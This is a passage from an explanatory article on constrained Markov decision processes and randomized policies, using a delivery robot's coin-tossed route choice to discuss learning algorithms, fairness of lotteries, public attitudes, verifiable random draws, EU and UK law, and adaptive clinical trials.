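of the optimum, where $B$ bounds the difference between any single-step reward $r_i$ and its required average $c_i$. For the camera, $B=1/2$, so the loss is at most 0.0625. The actual loss is zero, since the camera ends up alternating. The proof assumes that some policy meets all the limits with a margin, and that each period's average is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run average. A variant replaces the second assumption with a suitable choice of period length.

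A smaller step size improves the guarantee on reward but delays the correction. With $\eta=0.05$, the camera watches the front door for 40 steps before first turning to the back door, and remains about 20 steps behind its target. This shortfall disappears in a long-run average but could matter in a short deployment.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues tested an agent that had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four respective regions. They ran the trained agent 100 times for 200,000 steps, and every run met all four requirements. The agent's movements still included random noise, so the experiment tested multiplier-driven switching rather than a fully deterministic schedule.

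Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, store the accumulated violation itself in the state. Let $z$ be this running total, which rises when the agent falls short of its requirement and falls when it has some to spare. The agent then maximizes the reward

$$r(s,a)+\Phi(z)-\Phi(z'),$$

where $z'$ is the total after the action. The function $\Phi$ is zero for negative totals, rises slowly at first and then rises in a straight line. An action that adds to a positive total therefore costs the agent reward, and an action that reduces it earns reward back. Over a run, these terms cancel except for $-\Phi(z)$ at the final total, so only a violation that the agent hasn't made up by the end costs it anything.

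This single reward never changes, and the agent always takes an action with the highest estimated value, so it needs no coin. The earlier result that no single reward works doesn't rule this out, because the state now includes the running total.

The method also learns the transition probabilities. With high probability, both the total reward lost relative to the best stationary policy and the total violation grow no faster than $\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound on the average violation per step therefore halves when the number of steps quadruples. Yu and colleagues describe their algorithm as the first computationally efficient one to achieve this for weakly communicating processes, in which the agent can travel between all states that it can keep revisiting. They also assume that some stationary policy is optimal with the same averages from every starting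 state, and that the engineer knows a margin by which some policy can meet the limit.

### Where a schedule fails

A fixed schedule can't replace the coin when the agent makes a decision only once, such as the route for a single delivery, because there is nothing to alternate. Feedback doesn't help with such a decision either. In the monitoring problem, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' schedule meets the target for $R_1$ exactly only on average over many 10-step periods, not in any single period.

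A fixed schedule fails in a similar way when an outcome is irreversible, even if the agent has unlimited time. The schedule can set when the agent leaves its starting state, but whenever it leaves, it enters the forbidden state on 50% of runs, five times its limit. The only schedule that meets the limit is to wait forever, and then the agent never reaches the goal.

A schedule also fails against an opponent who can predict it. If the camera alternates between doors, an intruder who has watched it for a few minutes can enter by the door that will be unwatched next. If a fair coin toss picks the door at each step, the camera catches the intruder half the time. The camera watches each door equally often under both rules, but the calculations above assume that the environment doesn't react to the agent's pattern.

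The same distinction appears in repeated games. Fudenberg and Maskin remove the public coin that players use to coordinate, but still let players randomize privately when punishing someone who deviates. The punished player may do worse if they can't predict the punishers' actions. To make the punishers willing to randomize, Fudenberg and Maskin adjust the punishers' later payoffs so that every action in the mixture is equally good for them. These payoffs must be exact, so an approximate deterministic sequence wouldn't be enough.

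### Alternating across a fleet

A company that makes 100 deliveries a day can send every second trip by the fast route. This solves a different problem from the original, because the 98% limit now applies to all the trips together rather than to one trip.

For the fleet as a whole, alternating averages 7 minutes per trip and 2 failures per day, the same as tossing a coin before each trip. It also fixes the number of fast trips at 50, whereas with coin tosses this number has a standard deviation of 5. The number of failures becomes only slightly more predictable, because most of its variation comes from chance failures on the fast route. The probability of five or more failures in a day is 4.9% with alternation and 5.1% with coin tosses.

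How the company divides the trips matters if someone checks the robots individually. It could assign half of its robots permanently to the fast route, but each of those would fail on 4% of its trips. If every robot alternates, each has a long-run failure rate of 2%. A robot that starts with a safe trip will never have taken the fast route on more than half of its trips. Other limits need other patterns, such as one fast trip in four for a 99% chance of arrival. With five equally busy districts, the company needs to alternate in only one of them.

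Alternating routes can break the failure limit if the orders also follow a pattern. Suppose every second parcel is heavy, and the fast route fails on 8% of trips with heavy parcels but never with light ones. Its average failure rate across all parcels is still 4%, so a coin toss before each trip keeps the overall failure rate at 2%. But if alternation sends every heavy parcel by the fast route, the fleet fails on 4% of its trips, twice the limit. The company could avoid this by checking the failure rate for each kind of parcel and scheduling each kind separately. If it doesn't know which differences matter, it can still use a coin, pairing the trips and tossing once per pair to decide which trip takes the fast route. This keeps exactly 50 fast trips a day and brings the expected failure rate back to 2%.

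## Can a policy that tosses coins be accepted in safety-critical decisions?

Suppose the delivery robot's coin toss selects the fast route for a parcel of medicine, and the parcel never arrives. The customer then learns that a neighbour's parcel went by the safe route the same morning. The operator can prove that the policy is optimal under the 98% limit, but the customer still has grounds for complaint. The robot treated two like orders differently, for no reason other than the coin toss. And once the coin had landed, the operator knowingly sent this parcel out with a 4% risk of failure, twice the 2% that the limit allows.

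As Szepesvári notes in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, reproducible random numbers don't answer such complaints. Rerunning the toss shows only that it came up "fast", which the customer already knows.

How serious these complaints are depends on what the coin toss does. It may allocate a scarce good, put a particular person at risk, or keep a fleet's average within a limit.

### Allocating a scarce good

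Lotteries for scarce goods are common. Fortune (2026) reports that New York City uses them to allocate affordable housing and that they control access to The Wave, a rock formation in Arizona.

The economist Peter Diamond argued for such lotteries in 1967, as an objection to Harsanyi's theorem on group utility. Suppose Ann and Bob have equal claims to a single kidney, and it would be equally good for either to get it. The independence axiom then implies that tossing a coin is exactly as good as giving the kidney to Ann. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives Bob a chance. Anyone who agrees prefers a random choice between two options to either option itself, which violates independence in the same way as the robot operator's 98% limit.

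Once the coin picks Ann, the choice is again between giving her the kidney and tossing a coin, so a preference for tossing seems to require another toss, and so on forever. In 1989, the economist Mark Machina answered that Bob has already had his chance, and the past toss still counts. This is similar to the operator's reply that the limit applies to the whole policy. But the reply is stronger in Bob's case, because the toss gave him a chance at the kidney that he would otherwise have lacked, while a customer who would have chosen the safe route gains nothing from the robot's toss.

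The philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness explains what Bob is owed. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) applies it to algorithms. In Broome's terms, a person has a claim to a good if fairness is a reason for them to receive it. When several people have claims to something indivisible, a chance of getting it is the next best thing, which Broome calls "surrogate satisfaction". He thinks this also holds for unequal claims, because if equal claims deserve equal chances, a slightly weaker claim shouldn't reduce someone's chance to zero.

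Jain and colleagues turn this into two conditions. A stronger claim must bring a better chance, and everyone with a claim must have some chance. A lottery that makes each person's chance proportional to their claim meets both. If two patients have 51% and 49% chances of surviving a transplant, this lottery is almost a fair coin toss. But if their chances are 99% and 1%, even a small probability of choosing the second patient looks unfair to the first. Jain and colleagues therefore also consider giving some places to the strongest claimants and drawing lots only among people near the cutoff.

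Lotteries can also prevent the same people from losing every time. Suppose four employers each interview a quarter of the same applicants. If they all use the same ranking, they all reject the same 75%. If the applicants are equally good and each employer draws lots separately, the number of interviews stays the same, but only about 32% of applicants get none. In one of Jain and colleagues' simulations, a partial lottery lowered the expected success rate of the selections by 2%. With more than two decision-makers, it also led to a drop of more than 20% in the share of people rejected by all of them.

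Another test of lotteries used Swiss records of 78,294 unemployed people. The task was to offer help to the quarter most likely to stay unemployed for at least a year. Eleven models were trained on different samples of the data. Everyone whom all the models selected got a place, and the remaining places were filled by lottery among those whom only some selected. With one type of model, the lottery decided 32% of the places. The share of selected people who did stay unemployed that long fell only from 64.3% to 64.1%, because the models can't reliably tell apart the people in the lottery.

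This argument applies only when people compete for the same thing. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal trials, because whether one defendant is guilty doesn't depend on the strength of anyone else's case.

### Putting an identified person at risk

If somebody has to bear a burden, a lottery can share out the chance of bearing it. After a ship sank in 1841, crew members threw passengers out of an overcrowded lifeboat. *Decisions by coin toss* (Keren and Teigen, 2010) recounts the court case that followed. The judge held that the victims should have been chosen by lot, because only a method like that puts people with equal rights on an "equal footing".

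The delivery robot's risk is different because nobody has to bear it. The safe route is always available and takes six more minutes. A fair draw decides who bears the risk, but it doesn't justify creating the risk. The operator needs another reason for that, and the most convincing is that the customer would accept a 4% risk of failure for a faster delivery.

The operator could ask customers which route they want. If half of them or fewer choose the fast route, the fleet meets its limit without tossing a coin. If more than half choose it, the operator can draw lots among them to decide who gets it. No customer then bears a risk they didn't choose. This doesn't work if the risk falls on someone who isn't a customer, such as a pedestrian on the fast route.

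### Running a fleet under an average limit

A limit on a fleet's average failure rate does not determine how failures are distributed. With five equally busy districts, for example, policies that meet the same limit can treat customers very differently.

| Policy | Average time | Overall failure rate | Failure rate by district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast route in two districts, safe route in three | 7.6 minutes | 1.6% | 4% in two, 0% in three |
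| Fast in two, safe in two, coin in one | 7 minutes | 2% | 4% in two, 0% in two, 2% in one |
| Coin in all five | 7 minutes | 2% | 2% everywhere |

The first policy, the best deterministic one, puts all the risk on the same two districts. A customer there who orders 50 parcels a year loses two on average, while a customer in a safe district loses none. If those two districts are the poorest, the policy looks like discrimination, even though it makes no random choices and anyone can read it.

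The second policy is as fast as the third, but spreading the risk evenly requires a coin in all five districts. The operator can require an even spread by limiting the failure rate to 2% in each district. The best stationary policy then meets all five limits exactly by tossing a coin in every district. A fleet operator can therefore use randomization to treat customers more equally, although alternating the routes within each district would achieve the same averages without a coin.

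### What people think of coin tosses

Keren and Teigen ran ten experiments, most of them with Dutch students. In the first, an old woman and a young man both need the only free place in intensive care. The young man caused the accident, but he has longer to live. One group judged which argument was stronger, and another chose whether to save the woman, save the man or toss a coin. The table shows the results for this and other dilemmas.

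| Dilemma | Judged the arguments equally strong | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 59% | 17% |
| Intensive care, asked what is fairest | 76% | 36% |
| One kidney for two patients | 53% | 26% |
| Whose name goes first on an article | 42% | 30% |
| Theatre or concert | 42% | 52% |

When lives were at stake, many people who saw no reason to prefer either patient must still have rejected the coin. When one patient was certain to die, 31% chose the coin. The share was no higher, at 29%, when both patients would get intensive care but one unit offered an 80% chance of survival and the other 40%. This suggests that an operator can't rely on people accepting a coin because it only changes probabilities.

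The wording made a large difference. In the intensive care case, 30% would "toss a coin", but 67% would "use a random device" and 78% would give both patients "an equal chance". The coin's average acceptability rating also rose from 3.7 to 5.5 out of 10 when the doctor was related to one of the patients. People seem to value a coin more as protection against a biased decision-maker than as a way to break a tie.

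The aversion extends to other countries and to algorithms. *Lottery or Triage* (Thomas, Rooper and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15,380 people in 14 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. Respondents read that either a lottery or a committee of doctors would decide which nurses got a vaccine, and rated how appropriate that method was, from 0 to 100. The lottery averaged 37 and the committee 61. The committee scored higher in every country, although the lottery's rating ranged from 21 in Chile to 62 in India.

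Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, asked 358 Americans what to do when two equally good AI models disagree about a person. The cases included tumour detection, tax audits and airline seat upgrades. Respondents compared up to six solutions, two at a time. They picked a human expert in 79.5% of the comparisons that offered one, and a random choice in 27.9% of those that offered it. Random choice was about 11 percentage points more popular for rewards than for punishments. Respondents usually preferred keeping the original model to choosing at random, although Meyer and colleagues point out that the two are equally arbitrary for someone who deals with the system only once.

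People dislike random decisions partly because the randomness is visible. *Rituals of Reason* (2025) describes two experiments by Bouacida and Foucart in which people chose how to allocate a reward to half of a group. They tended to avoid an explicit lottery and choose procedures that were just as unpredictable and gave the same chance of winning, especially if these looked like a test of merit. An operator could therefore make a coin toss more acceptable by disguising it, but customers would then be accepting a procedure they had misunderstood.

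In most of these studies, the lottery had no practical advantage, whereas tossing a coin saves the robot three minutes per trip compared with the best deterministic policy. *People Reject Lotteries When Assigning Losses* (Nahari, Choshen-Hillel and Shaw, 2024) comes closest to the robot's case, because its lottery avoids waste. In one of its three studies, 180 students voted on real payments to online workers. Some could add 5 shekels to the pay of a randomly chosen half of the workers or to nobody's. Others could take 5 shekels from half of the workers or from all of them. In both versions, the lottery left half of the workers with 15 shekels and half with 10, and the alternative left everyone with 10. Significantly fewer students chose the lottery when it took money away than when it added money.

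The other two studies found the same pattern with imagined bonuses. Nahari and colleagues attribute the pattern to an expectation that people will resent losing something by a coin toss, but in the study that measured this expectation, it explained only about an eighth of the difference. The pattern suggests that the robot's operator will find it easier to offer a random chance of a faster delivery than a random chance of losing a parcel, even if the policy is the same.

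### Making the coin toss checkable

An operator can answer some of the objections by logging every random draw. If the log includes the seed (the number from which a program generates its random choices), an auditor can rerun each toss and check that the robot followed it. A single trip that doesn't match then reveals a fault, as it would with a deterministic policy.

A private log doesn't rule out cheating, because the operator could try many seeds and keep one that gives favoured customers the safe route. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, propose cryptographic methods that let outsiders check an automated decision without seeing everything in advance. For the robot, a scheme of this kind could work as follows:

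1. The operator picks a secret seed and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of it. Nobody can work out the seed from the fingerprint, but the operator can no longer change it unnoticed.
2. The operator fixes and publishes a numbered list of the day's orders, with the customers' names removed.
3. A public event that the operator can't control, such as a national lottery draw, supplies a second number.
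4. A program combines the seed, the public number and each order number to produce the toss for that order.
5. At the end of the day, the operator reveals the seed, and anyone can check the fingerprint and repeat the calculation.

The operator has to fix the order numbers before the public draw. If it could change them afterwards, it could give a favoured customer a number that gets the safe route.

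Kroll and colleagues apply their approach to the US diversity visa lottery. In 2011, the State Department had to cancel the results because a programming error caused about 90% of the winners to come from the first two days of applications. Such an error is easier to find if outsiders can check the draw.

The operator can also publish the probabilities in advance. Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia, in *Fair Sortition Made Transparent*, do this for citizens' assemblies, whose members have to match the population in age, sex and other respects. An algorithm first prepares a numbered list of possible assemblies that makes the volunteers' chances of selection as equal as possible. The organizers then draw one assembly from the list, each with the same probability, which they can do in public with numbered balls. Volunteers can work out their own chances from the share of listed assemblies that include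 them.

Another remedy is to remove the coin from the final system. Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta studied this in 2019 for classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories such as "approve" and "reject". Training a classifier under constraints often produces a random mixture of several classifiers, for the same reason that the robot's optimum is a mixture of two routes. Cotter and colleagues replace the random number with a hash, a scrambled number computed from the features of the case. The same case then always gets the same answer, so a rejected applicant can't get approved by reapplying with the same details.

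Two nearly identical applicants can still get different answers, because a small change in the features changes the hash completely. The method also works poorly if many cases have exactly the same features, since they all get the same answer. The original robot is the extreme example, because all its trips have the same features. Adding the customer's address would distinguish the trips, but each address would then always get the same route. About half of the customers would always bear a 4% risk, with no real chance of the safe route. Including the order number avoids this, but the result is then almost the same as a logged coin toss.

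| Remedy | Objection it meets | Objection that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Logged seed | Nobody can reproduce or test the decision | The operator may have chosen the seed |
| Publicly verifiable draw | The operator may have rigged the draw | Nobody can say why this person lost |
| Probabilities published in advance | People don't know which rule applies to them | Like cases still get different outcomes |
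| Hash of the case | Identical cases get different outcomes | Similar cases get different outcomes for no good reason |

None of these remedies lowers the 4% risk after the toss. The operator can only obtain the customer's consent or stop using the fast route.

### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. When such decisions are allowed, the person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

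In February 2025, the same court explained what the information has to include. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that a complicated formula isn't enough. It suggested that it might help to say how different personal data would have changed the outcome.

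An operator can explain a coin toss simply by saying that the probability was one half and the draw came up "fast". But no change in the customer's data would have changed the outcome, so the operator couldn't give the kind of explanation the court suggested. In its ruling, the court didn't say whether "you lost a fair draw", though an accurate description of the procedure, is an acceptable explanation.

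The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These systems must be able to log events automatically, and people significantly affected by certain high-risk systems can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Logging the random seed fits the first requirement well. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act specifically permits or prohibits random draws.

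Some narrower rules do address them. In England, the School Admissions Code forbids local authorities from using random allocation as the main way of filling all the oversubscribed schools in an area. An individual school may use a lottery under conditions that resemble the remedies above: it must explain in advance how the lottery works, have someone independent supervise it, and hold a new draw each time it offers a place from the waiting list.

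Courts are stricter with their own judges. Keren and Teigen describe a Michigan judge who tossed a coin to decide where two children would spend Christmas, and a New York judge who tossed one to choose between jail sentences of 20 and 30 days. Both were disciplined. The New York judge's critics objected to the procedure but did not claim that the sentence was wrong.

British safety law requires employers to reduce risks to workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Courts take this to mean that an employer must adopt a precaution unless its burden is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The robot's constrained goal does not include this test, so meeting its limit is not enough. If the fast route put pedestrians at risk, the operator would have to show that the safe route's six extra minutes were grossly disproportionate to the risk it would avoid.

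Technical standards also use averages, but for a different purpose. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, sets targets for the average probability that a safety function fails dangerously. For some functions, the target is between one failure in 100 uses and one in 1,000. These calculations cover random hardware faults, but a decision to take the riskier route half the time is part of the design, so an engineer couldn't justify it just by adding its risk to the hardware average.

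### Clinical trials

Randomization is standard in clinical trials, even though health is at stake. A randomized controlled trial assigns patients to treatments by chance so that the groups are comparable and changes over time don't distort the result. If half of the patients get a new treatment and the other half get the existing one, half will receive whichever is worse.

Response-adaptive trials reduce this drawback by using the results so far to choose the next patient's treatment or its probability. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes for Response-Adaptive Procedures in Clinical Trials* (Baas, Braaksma and Boucherie, 2024) treats the design of such a trial as a constrained MDP. The state records how many patients have had each treatment and how many of them recovered. The objective is to maximize the expected number of recoveries in the trial. The constraints can limit the probability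 of finding a difference between treatments when there is none, and set a minimum probability of detecting a real difference.

Each of these probabilities depends on a different assumption about the treatments. The limit on false findings applies when they are equally good, and the requirement to detect a difference applies when one is better by at least a given amount. Baas and colleagues therefore change the usual constrained MDP so that each constraint can use its own probabilities for patient outcomes. They prefer constraints to penalties because a constraint predictably rules out some policies, whereas the effect of a penalty is harder to know in advance.

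Trial designers can also require a minimum amount of randomization. Each patient's probability of receiving the existing treatment must lie between $1-p$ and $p$, where $p$ is at least 1/2. With $p=0.9$, every patient has at least a 10% chance of either treatment, so in a trial of 100 patients, at least 10 are expected to receive each one. Without further constraints, one end of this range is always optimal, but constraints on statistical errors can make a probability inside the range necessary, which means more randomization than the designers' minimum.

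Patients in a trial are identified people, and some of them receive a treatment that turns out to be worse. This is easier to accept than the robot's coin toss because nobody knows at the start which treatment is better, and the patients agree to take part after learning that chance will decide. As results come in, researchers become less uncertain about which treatment is better, which is one reason to shift the probabilities towards the one that seems better. In its 2019 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration encourages researchers to consider such adaptive randomization, among other designs, but notes that it is controversial.

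The robot's operator already knows which route is riskier, so the operator learns nothing from the toss. Of the reasons that help to justify a trial, only consent could apply here, and the customer would have to give it.
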